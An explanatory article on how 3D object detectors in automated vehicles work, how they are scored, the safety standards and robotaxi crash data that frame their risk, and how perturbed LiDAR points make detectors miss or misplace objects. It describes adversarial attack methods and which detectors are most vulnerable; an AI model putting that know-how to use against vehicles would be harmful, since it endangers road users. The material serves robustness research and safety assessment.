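# Vulnerability of 3D object detection in autonomous driving to perturbations, and how its errors reach planning and control

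## How an automated vehicle gets from sensor data to steering and braking

3D object detection means finding the vehicles, people and other objects around an automated vehicle and estimating each one's position, size, orientation and type. Neural networks do this many times a second using data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Their output can change sharply when fog, a dirty lens, a failing component or deliberate manipulation alters the data, even though the objects on the road are the same. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, that such an error matters only if it persists through the later software and changes how the vehicle moves.

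The classic design, which engineers call modular, splits the work among separate programs, each of which passes its output to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes this design as widespread in industry. One example is Autoware, an open-source driving system whose design documents list what passes between the stages. The example used here is one frame (one round of sensor data) from an automated vehicle, called the ego vehicle, that is following a car along a straight road and has to detect it.

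### What the sensors measure

A camera records appearance as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. That makes it the best of the common sensors for identifying objects, but it does not measure distance. Software has to estimate depth from the image, and Mao, Shi and colleagues warn in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) that these estimates normally have large errors. Cameras also perform poorly at night, in fog and when facing a low sun.

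LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return. The distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. For a car 30 m away, the round trip takes 200 billionths of a second. Some units measure a shift in frequency instead of timing pulses. Each return has a distance and two angles, which software converts into x, y and z coordinates. The set of 3D points from one sweep is called a point cloud.

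LiDAR points are accurate but sparse. Beams that leave the sensor 0.4° apart are about 35 cm apart at 50 m, so they cross a standing adult roughly five times. LiDAR does not record colour, and *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that it detects dark and mirror-like objects poorly. Fog, rain and snow scatter the light, and mud on the sensor's window blocks it.

Radar transmits radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz. It measures range and angle, and it uses the Doppler shift to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding, which neither a camera nor an ordinary pulsed LiDAR measures directly. Radar works as well in darkness as in daylight, but it provides limited detail. Conventional automotive radar does not measure height; newer "4D" radar does, but at a resolution that *RadarGaussianDet3D* (2025) puts well below LiDAR's. Metal returns a strong signal, while wood is almost transparent to radar.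 An echo that arrives by way of a reflective surface can appear as a second object where there is nothing. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point to studies in which water and dust on the radar's cover weakened the signal, so *AD$^2$* slightly overstates radar's robustness when it describes it as independent of the weather.

### From sensor data to a list of objects

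The detector receives images, a point cloud or both, and returns a list of 3D bounding boxes. A 3D bounding box is a cuboid around one object. With the confidence score that detectors attach to it, the box is a vector of nine entries:

B = (x, y, z, l, w, h, θ, class, s)

The first three numbers give the centre of the cuboid, and the next three give its length, width and height. The heading θ is the object's rotation angle on the ground plane, and s is the score, from 0 to 1. The car ahead might be represented as (30, 0, 0.75, 4, 2, 1.5, 0, car, 0.95), which describes a car of ordinary size, 30 m in front of the ego vehicle and pointing the same way. Some datasets add two entries for velocity along the ground. The class comes from a fixed list. ROS's *ObjectClassification*, a message format for robot software, has twelve labels, including "pedestrian", "unknown" and one for objects a vehicle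 can safely drive over, such as a leaf.

Each sensor is weak where another is strong, so most designs use sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate. Fusion can combine raw data, intermediate features inside a network, or finished decisions, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025). The modules in Autoware's *Perception component design* include networks that process point clouds and images together, and an "object merger" that combines the object lists from separate detectors.

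### From the list of objects to the brake pedal

The tracker receives a new list of boxes every frame. It matches each box to an existing track, which is the record of one object over successive frames, or starts a new track. Matching is hard in busy traffic, where several boxes may fit several tracks, and *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, calls it the central challenge of this approach. If the match is correct, the change in the object's position gives its speed. For example, if the car's box is 30 m away in one frame and 29.5 m away a tenth of a second later, the gap is closing at 5 m/s. Real trackers smooth over many frames because no single pair of boxes is that reliable. Autoware also feeds tracks back to the detection stage to keep objects that a detector briefly misses.

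The prediction stage takes the tracks and a lane map, outputs several possible paths for each object over the next several seconds, and assigns a probability to each path.

The planner combines these paths with the map, the traffic lights and the ego vehicle's position and speed. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, it also receives the positions of points on any obstacle, recognised or not, which it uses for emergency stops. It outputs a trajectory, usually 10 seconds long in steps of 0.1 seconds, with a position, speed and acceleration at each step. A separate validation module then tests the trajectory. One test uses time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the car ahead, that is 29.5 m divided by 5 m/s, or 5.9 seconds.

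Control turns the trajectory into motion. One controller computes the steering angle of the tyres, and another computes the velocity and acceleration. In Autoware's *Control component design*, a gate limits abnormal values, such as a sudden jump in steering, and a lookup table converts the target acceleration into accelerator and brake pedal positions. If the planner slows for a car that is not there, this conversion produces the same pedal positions as it would for a real car.

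Some newer systems use a single learned network to turn sensor data into a trajectory. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). These systems are usually called "end-to-end", but people use the term loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to any learned system whose parts are trained together towards the final driving behaviour, even if the system still has recognisable stages.

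Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, combines modular and end-to-end design. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model end to end but keeps explicit objects within it, and a separate onboard layer checks the finished trajectories. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president argued that competitors introduce risks by relying on single end-to-end systems, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. Autoware now offers a learned planner, but according to its *Architecture 2.0*, the rule-based stack remains the default. Zhang and colleagues leave end-to-end driving out of their survey, so their account of how errors spread applies to modular vehicles.

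### How researchers score a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. The most common rule for deciding whether two boxes match uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

The car from before is 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high, with a volume of 12 m³. If the detector's box has the right size but sits half a metre too far forward, it shares 3.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 10.5 m³ with the true box. Together the two boxes cover 12 + 12 − 10.5 = 13.5 m³, so the IoU is 0.78. If the box is half a metre too far to one side instead, the shared volume drops to 9 m³, the total rises to 15 m³, and the IoU is 0.60. KITTI, an early benchmark, requires 70% overlap for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*,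 so the first box counts as a correct detection and the second does not. For a pedestrian in a box 60 cm square, an error of 20 cm along one side is enough to lower the IoU to the 50% limit.

Average precision (AP) turns these matches into a score for one class of object. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it has found. Both depend on how low a confidence score one accepts, so the calculation goes down the list from the most confident box. Suppose there are four real cars and the detector returns five boxes:

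| Confidence | Matches a real car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

For every level of recall r, AP takes the best precision p that the detector reaches at that level or a higher one, and averages over all levels:

AP = ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

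Here the best precision is 1 up to a recall of one half, 0.75 from there to three quarters, and 0 beyond, because the detector never finds the fourth car. So AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.69. If glare hides the car that scored 0.90, AP falls to 0.42. The drop is the same whether the car was 8 m or 80 m away, which is one reason to be careful about using AP to measure safety. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP.

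Most scores in this field come from three datasets. KITTI (2012) has 7,481 training and 7,518 test point clouds with matching images, all from daytime drives in Germany in good weather. nuScenes (2020) has 1,000 scenes from Singapore and the United States, some at night or in rain, and includes radar. Waymo Open (2020) is by far the largest, with about 230,000 frames and 12 million labelled boxes.

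KITTI and nuScenes scores are not interchangeable. KITTI's 3D benchmark is based on the overlap of 3D boxes (cvlibs, *Object Detection Evaluation*), whereas nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. In nuScenes matching, a half-metre error therefore counts the same whether it is forward or sideways.

### Kinds of perturbation and kinds of error

A perturbation is any change to the sensor data, natural or deliberate, that leaves the real objects on the road as they were. There are four kinds, which differ in who or what causes the change and where it enters.

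Natural corruptions are those that nobody designs, such as fog, glare, a worn-out laser diode, or a camera that has drifted out of alignment with the LiDAR even though each sensor still works on its own. Possenti and colleagues sort natural faults by root cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these.

Digital changes are edits to the data itself. A researcher alters pixel values or moves points in a recording, then runs the detector on the result. This is easy and exact, but a roadside attacker has no such access to the vehicle's data. Software can also imitate natural corruptions. Much of the evidence on bad weather comes from such simulations because, as Song, Liu and colleagues explain in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), collecting large amounts of real bad-weather data costs too much.

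Interference acts on the sensor from outside. An attacker can fire laser pulses that imitate a LiDAR's own echoes, send false waveforms to a radar or shine a strong light into a camera. Altered objects change the scene in front of the sensor, for example through a printed patch on a vehicle or an image projected onto the road. In that case the sensor measures correctly, and the mistake arises in the network.

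Digital edits, interference and altered objects are usually adversarial perturbations, meaning that someone chose them to make the network's output wrong. An attack is called white-box if the attacker knows the network's internals and black-box otherwise.

The detector's errors take several forms, whatever their cause. It can miss a real object (a false negative) or report a phantom object that is not there (a false positive). It can also misplace an object by giving its box the wrong position, size or heading. If the box is far enough off to fail the matching rule, AP counts it as one phantom plus one missed object, although the planner still receives a box close to the real object. The detector can also misclassify an object, so that prediction may treat a cyclist as a car. Finally, a detection can be correct but late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 m during an extra 0.2 seconds of delay,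 which AP does not measure. Zhang and colleagues collected attacks in which printed or projected patches aimed at cameras cause each of these errors.

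## Why this weakness is considered especially dangerous in a vehicle

Networks that classify photographs or transcribe speech are also sensitive to small changes in their input, but the result is usually no worse than a wrong label or word. The argument that this sensitivity is more dangerous in a vehicle combines seven claims about how automated vehicles work and where they drive.

### The argument

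The planner gets most of its information about obstacles from the detector. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues tested this dependence in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by falsifying the object data that reaches the driving software in a traffic simulator. They ran 18,356 simulations of vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights, just over half of them with false data. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom vehicles, angular errors and delays all raised the odds of a collision. An error they call linear drift brought vehicles closer together without a statistically significant rise in collisions. Simulations of one intersection cannot give crash rates for real roads, but they show that wrong object data can be enough to cause a crash.

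There is also little time to correct a mistake. A car at 30 mph covers 13 m every second. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that it needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet, assuming one second to react. They cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles, within the human range of 0.5 to 2 seconds, but up to 8 seconds when the system disengages. People who only supervise the driving lose concentration and react late, so they are a weak safeguard, and a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel.

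The detector's input comes from public space, where both passers-by and the weather can affect it. A bank, by contrast, can control who sends data to its fraud-detection software. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, count vandalised signs, blocked views, bad weather and low sun among the causes of perception errors. None of these requires access to the vehicle or its software.

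Smoothing and tracking work best against brief errors, but errors can last. Suppose a detector misses a certain car in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in ten given consecutive frames would be one in ten billion. But frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so whatever caused the miss in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Nascimento and colleagues distinguish transient faults, such as a bit flipped by electromagnetic interference, from intermittent ones, such as a loose LiDAR connection that fails at certain temperatures, and permanent ones, which last until someone repairs the part. As an example of a lasting natural error, they describe an insect on a rear camera that the surround-view software turned into a giant fly blocking the scene. Zhang and colleagues grade attacks on continuity, meaning how reliably they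 sustain an error over successive frames, and give at most a medium grade to an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames.

The network often gives no warning that its output is wrong. Its confidence score is also an output, so a perturbation that produces a wrong box can also give that box a high score. A missed object has no box and therefore no score. Vassilev and colleagues note that uncertainty is hard to estimate in a deep network unless its designers built in a way to do so. They ran several detectors side by side and used the disagreement between them as a substitute for an uncertainty estimate. This fails if all the detectors make the same mistake.

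The vehicles in a fleet typically run the same version of the software, so a perturbation that fools one robotaxi will probably fool the next one that meets it. The risk therefore extends beyond the people around one car, unlike the risk from a tired driver.

People outside the vehicle bear much of the harm, and they never agreed to the risk. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 64 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles that a reasonable person would, or might, report to the police. In 31 of them the Waymo was empty. Most of those 31 caused only property damage, but anyone hurt in the others was outside the robotaxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar share, 52%, across all US operators. These figures cover crashes of every kind, and the robotaxi probably did not cause most of them, so they show who is exposed to harm but not how often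 perception errors cause it.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Safety engineers have standard terms for most of this. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who apply it rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt. S3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries.
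- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter.
- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how easily the driver or other people could still avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of them could; at C3, fewer than 90% could.

The ratings determine an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. When no rating is zero, the level follows from their sum:

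S + E + C = 7 → A, 8 → B, 9 → C, 10 → D

If the three ratings add up to less than 7, ordinary quality management is enough. An automated vehicle might fail to register a stationary car ahead on a fast road. The crash could kill (S3), driving in traffic is an everyday situation (E4), and without a driver hardly anyone could prevent the crash (C3). The ratings add up to 10, so the level is D, the strictest. If an attentive driver could brake in time in 95% of cases, controllability would be C2 and the level would be C.

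Exposure in this scheme describes the driving situation, not the fault. A perturbation that occurs once in ten years therefore gets the same rating as a daily one if both would hide a car in ordinary traffic. The scheme is designed this way because the level determines how much effort must go into making the failure rare.

A detector that misses a car in fog may have no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because every chip works and the software runs as written. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. It centres on triggering conditions, which are specific circumstances in a driving scenario that set off hazardous behaviour. Low sun behind a white lorry could be one. Developers are supposed to look for unknown triggering conditions, which is difficult with neural networks because nobody can list in advance all the inputs that a network will misread.

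ISO 21448 does not cover attacks, which fall under the vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021). ISO/SAE 21434 rates risk by combining the possible damage with the feasibility of the attack, so here difficulty does reduce the rated risk. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge the attacker needs. The same failure to detect a car can therefore fall under any of the three standards, depending on whether a broken sensor, sunlight or an attacker caused it.

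### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a vehicle model in the countries that apply it. The consolidated text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each vehicle type, including risks from interactions between its parts, and to test their protective measures before approval. The list of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of sensor data, but the example of such manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and the regulation does not mention cameras, LiDAR or neural networks. Manufacturers must still consider "any other relevant risk", which includes a patch that hides a car from the detector, although the regulation does not specify how to test for it.

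A vote on clarifying the regulation's scope is due in March 2027, according to the *UN R155* page (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving as two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation, GTR No. 26. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also record safety data and monitor their vehicles after sale. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption.

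The draft UN rules rely less on fixed pass/fail tests than on in-service monitoring, audited management and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). How thoroughly a company tests its detector against perturbations will therefore depend largely on its own safety case and the authority that examines it. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

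### Has an attack ever caused a crash?

There appears to be no public record of a malicious attack on a vehicle's perception causing a crash on a public road. The evidence that such attacks can work comes from researchers' tests on recorded data, in simulators and on test vehicles. Some attacks are also hard to carry out. Zhang and colleagues judge that it is still difficult to make a modern LiDAR and a robust detector register a phantom object less than 5 m away, where it would be most likely to trigger emergency braking directly.

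The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because crash reports might not reveal an attack. US operators write their own accounts of each crash for the federal regulator, and Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the accounts they read. Jang found that at least 46% of the accounts of crashes with police involvement did not mention the police. A sticker removed by the next morning could easily go unreported. Still, years of robotaxi service without a known case suggest that such attacks are at most rare.

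One reason may be that cruder sabotage is easier. Someone who wants to cause a crash can drop a stone from a bridge or steal a stop sign, which endangers human drivers too. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of neural networks. The ease of such sabotage is a good reason not to rank perception attacks high among the threats to any single car. This argument is weaker for an attacker who wants to stay hidden or affect many cars, since an altered object can stay by the road after the attacker has left. It also doesn't apply to fog, glare and dirt, which occur without an attacker.

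Another objection is that the rest of the vehicle corrects or discards many of the detector's errors. A second sensor may contradict the first, and a tracker may discard a phantom object that appears in only one frame. Zhang and colleagues base their survey on this point. A detector's failure rate in the laboratory is therefore a poor estimate of the danger on the road. But the vehicle is least able to correct errors that persist and affect several sensors or frames in the same way, and these are the errors that the argument concerns.

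### What robotaxi crash rates show

The most direct objection is that Waymo's vehicles meet glare, rain, dirt and odd objects every day, yet crash less often than human drivers.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers work for Waymo and used its data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo's regularly updated data page, *Safety Impact*, now covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 82% fewer with any injury.

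In a July 2026 preprint, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but the rate in Austin was 4% higher, based on a small sample. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the overall driving population.

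Automated cars have an advantage in injuries partly because some of them are empty when they crash. Jang estimates that, across all driverless operators, empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. This does not explain why automated cars have fewer crashes.

The figures are evidence that natural perturbations do not often cause crashes in a well-developed system. For instance, if phantom objects regularly made Waymo's cars brake for nothing, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they do human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so the data do not prove that Waymo's cars are rear-ended less often, but they give no sign that it happens more often.

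However, the good record is Waymo's, not that of automated driving in general. IIHS points out that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so no one can calculate their crash rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware in simulation and on a test track. They measured about three crashes per thousand miles, which they put at roughly 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi service, so this result is weak evidence about Waymo's competitors, but it shows that crash rates can differ greatly between automated systems.

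Rare events are harder to judge. Waymo had no fatal crash in the IIHS data, but human drivers in the same areas were involved in only about one per 45 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one. The IIHS data also contained only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether the rate was better or worse than the human one. More miles make the comparison easier. Waymo's larger dataset has nine cyclist injury crashes, where the human rate would predict 65.

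Ordinary driving, no matter how many miles, cannot show how well cars would withstand an attack, because an attacker looks for conditions that the cars have not encountered and that are therefore missing from any average over those miles.

### Failures shared by a whole fleet

Crash rates are least informative about failures that many vehicles share. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of crashing because of a detector error, independent errors would cause about one crash a year. If all the cars instead shared a flaw that made every one of them crash under a condition with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, there would be no such crashes in almost every year, but 1,000 in a year when the condition occurred.

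With n cars and a yearly crash probability p for each, the long-run average is np crashes a year in both cases. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly totals spread around that average, is np(1 − p) if the errors are independent and n²p(1 − p), n times as much, if they are shared. After five years the first fleet would probably have had about five crashes and the second none, so the second would look safer.

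Real fleets fall between these extremes, because cars encounter the same trigger at different times. In December 2023, two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and both vehicles mispredicted the pickup's path. The error was in prediction rather than detection, but the incident shows how a shared flaw can cause a second collision before anyone has time to fix it. Waymo recalled the software two months later.

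Vehicles in a fleet may also share an operator. The UK warned in an April 2026 presentation to a UN working group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that a company under cyberattack could send unauthorised requests to its automated vehicles, and that Regulation 155 does not define how to manage this risk. Such an attack bypasses perception, but the harm would also spread because the vehicles have something in common, in this case their operator.

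Shared software also makes it easier to respond to a flaw across a whole fleet. Cruise took all its driverless cars off public roads after one of them dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. A corrected detector can reach every car within days, while nobody can retrain all human drivers that way. But someone has to notice the flaw first, and if its trigger is rare, the first sign may be a crash.

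## How changed LiDAR points make a detector miss or misplace objects

A flaw shared by a whole fleet is probably in software, and the detector is the first learned software that processes the sensor data. LiDAR detectors are the easiest to study because their input is a list of points with coordinates in metres. Researchers can state exactly how far they moved each point and check how the predicted bounding boxes change.

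### From points to boxes

Most LiDAR detectors begin by sorting the points into a grid of voxels, which are small boxes, or pillars, which are tall columns. SECOND, a widely used voxel detector, normally uses voxels 5 cm long, 5 cm wide and 10 cm high. PointPillars, the best-known pillar detector, uses columns 16 cm square and 4 m high. Some detectors skip the grid and process the raw points. This preserves exact positions, but *PointLAM* (2026) notes that it takes more computation and makes it harder to capture an object's wider surroundings.

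The detector then turns each occupied cell into a short list of numbers, called features. SECOND simply averages the n points in a voxel:

v = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

PointPillars keeps more detail, describing each point by its coordinates, the strength of its echo, and its distance from both the centre of the pillar and the average position of the points in it. A small network turns each description into features, and PointPillars then takes the highest value of each feature among the points in the pillar. One extra point can therefore change the features of the whole pillar.

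Next, convolutional layers combine each cell with its neighbours. Most voxels are empty, so voxel detectors use sparse convolutions, which skip the empty ones. The result therefore depends on which voxels contain points as well as on the numbers in them, and this is the first step where a small shift can have a large effect. The car from the earlier example is 4 m long with its centre 30 m away, so its rear is at 28 m. If a laser point on the bumper measures 28.02 m, it might be the only point in a voxel that covers 28.00 to 28.05 m. Moving the point 2 cm away from the ego vehicle keeps it in that voxel and changes the average slightly. Moving it 3 cm closer, to 27.99 m, puts it in the next voxel. The first voxel is then empty and the next one is occupied, so the later layers receive a different pattern.

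These layers produce a map of the scene from above, and the last part of the network, the head, turns it into boxes. An anchor head starts with boxes of preset sizes all over the map, scores each one and corrects its position and size. CenterPoint, whose design *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes as dominant on nuScenes, uses a heatmap instead. It scores each cell of the map for how likely it is to contain the centre of an object, then takes the size, heading and velocity from the features at each peak. If changed points move the peak to a neighbouring cell, the size and heading also come from different features.

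Finally, the software discards duplicate boxes and any box whose confidence score is below a threshold. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six detectors with a threshold of 0.1. At that threshold, a car whose score falls from 0.12 to 0.09 is no longer detected, although the network's output has hardly changed.

Several overlapping boxes usually remain around each object. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Suppose a well-placed box scores 0.65 and a box half a metre to the side scores 0.62. If a few shifted points raise the misplaced box to 0.66, the software deletes the well-placed one. Under KITTI's matching rule, the car then counts as missed.

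### Searching for the most harmful small change

Developers train a detector by adjusting the network to reduce its detection loss, a number that measures how far its boxes are from the correct ones. An attack leaves the network alone and adjusts the points to increase the loss. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a toolkit for testing detectors, write the problem for moved points in essentially this form:

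maximise L(f(p₁ + δ₁, …, p_N + δ_N), G), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point i

Here f is the detector, L is the detection loss, pᵢ is a measured point, δᵢ is its shift, and G stands for the correct boxes. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 10 cm, the attacker can move each point up to 10 cm in any direction from where the LiDAR measured it. In a sweep of 100,000 points, the attacker has 300,000 numbers to choose, three for each point.

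There are too many combinations of point shifts to try them all, but a white-box attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how a tiny shift of each point would change the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves all the points slightly in the direction that increases the loss and pulls back any that exceed the budget.

Such a search finds a harmful change, but not necessarily the most harmful one. A large drop in accuracy proves that the detector is vulnerable within that budget, but a poor search may cause only a small drop even when the detector is vulnerable.

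The search is harder for LiDAR than for images. In an image, an attack changes the value of a pixel but the pixel stays where it is. A LiDAR point can change cells, and the sorting into cells is not differentiable: a tiny shift either leaves a point in its cell or moves it abruptly into another, so the gradient gives no warning of the jump. Averaging causes a further problem. All the points in a voxel have the same gradient,

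∂L/∂pᵢ = (1/n) ∂L/∂v

so the search pushes them all the same way and cannot reshape the surface within a voxel.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, measured the effect of these problems on SECOND with KITTI data. With a budget of 10 cm, SECOND kept 98.6% of its mAP if each point stayed assigned to its original voxel. It kept 93.8% when they reassigned the moved points to voxels, as a working detector would. With a budget of 7 cm, the attack even raised mAP by 3%. SECOND fell to 70.8% of its original mAP at 10 cm only when they reversed the direction of the shifts. With voxels 16 cm wide or more, the reversal made the attack weaker. Where reversal strengthened the attack, the search had been choosing poor directions, so part of SECOND's apparent robustness may come from the difficulty of the search. The authors decline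 to conclude that voxel detectors are more robust.

In *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) bypassed the grid by training a second network to alter the voxel features directly, after the points had been sorted. Alterations equivalent to moving points about 0.9 to 2.6 cm, within the usual measurement error of a LiDAR, cut mAP by 8% for SECOND on KITTI and by 24% for CenterPoint on nuScenes. Because these alterations skip the sorting step, moving real points by the same distance might do less or more harm.

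Sparse data makes small objects especially vulnerable. When only about five rows of beams cross a pedestrian, losing one row removes about a fifth of the data on that person. On KITTI, Abraha and colleagues recorded drops of 13% for pedestrians and 14% for cyclists but only 0.2% for cars.

A LiDAR measures distance along each beam, so interfering with the timing of its pulses can move a point towards or away from the sensor but not sideways. Searches that let each point move freely in three dimensions can therefore produce point clouds that no real LiDAR would record.

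### Moving, removing and adding points

An attacker who can edit the point cloud can also delete or insert points. To delete points, researchers usually compute the gradient for every point, remove the points with the largest gradients, and repeat. To add points, they start near the most influential existing points and adjust the new points during the search. Researchers limit how many points are added or deleted, because limiting how far each point moves is not enough when the original and edited clouds no longer match point for point. They often also limit the Chamfer distance, which is based on the average distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other.

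*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) classes moving, removing and adding LiDAR points as digital attacks. Similar errors also occur without an attack. Vibration moves points, fog removes them, and pulses from another car's LiDAR can add them. An attacker, however, can choose to change the points that most affect detection.

In 2022, Zhang, Hou and Yuan compared how moving, removing and adding LiDAR points affected eight detectors, using KITTI and Waymo data. On KITTI, moving points by up to 10 cm cut the detectors' mAP to an average of 47% of its original value. Removing 2% of the points cut it to 63%, and adding 164 points cut it to 82%.

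Individual detectors differed widely from these averages. When points moved, Voxel-RCNN kept 80% of its mAP, while PointPillars kept only 7%, falling from 67.2 to 4.9. Zhang, Hou and Yuan looked for the cause by changing PointPillars one part at a time. Changing the pillars' width made no consistent difference. But when they left out each point's distance from the centre of its pillar and from the average position of the points in it, PointPillars kept 64% of its mAP. These distances are often only a few centimetres, so a 10 cm shift can be larger than the distance itself.

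PDV was the most accurate detector on unchanged data but the most affected by removing or adding points, so a high benchmark score does not guarantee robustness. PDV is probably vulnerable to these changes because it uses the number of points in a candidate box to help set its confidence.

### Newer detectors under five attacks

Detectors have become more accurate since 2022. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues tested whether detectors have also become more robust. They compared two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. PillarNeSt combines pillars with a heatmap head like CenterPoint's. FocalFormer3D combines voxels with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of a scene to each other. On unchanged nuScenes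 data, FocalFormer3D had the highest mAP, 70.5, and PointPillars the lowest, 35.9.

Three of the five attacks are white-box searches that move, add or remove points to lower the detector's confidence, which depends on two of its outputs:

confidence = √(P × IoU)

P is the probability of the class, and IoU is the network's estimate of how well its box fits. If P is 0.9 and IoU is 0.8, the confidence is 0.85. If the attack reduces IoU to 0.02, the confidence drops to 0.13, even though the network still gives a 90% probability that the object is a car.

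A fourth attack, also white-box, suppresses the network's intermediate features that contribute most to detection and strengthens the others. The fifth, LiDAttack, is black-box. It adds a few points near an object, varies them repeatedly and keeps the variants that lower the detector's score most.

The table gives the percentage of AP that each detector lost on nuScenes. The first number in each cell is for cars, and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together.

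| Detector | Moved points | Added points | Removed points | Feature attack | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 / 85.8 | 3.9 / 21.9 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 / 81.5 | 7.8 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
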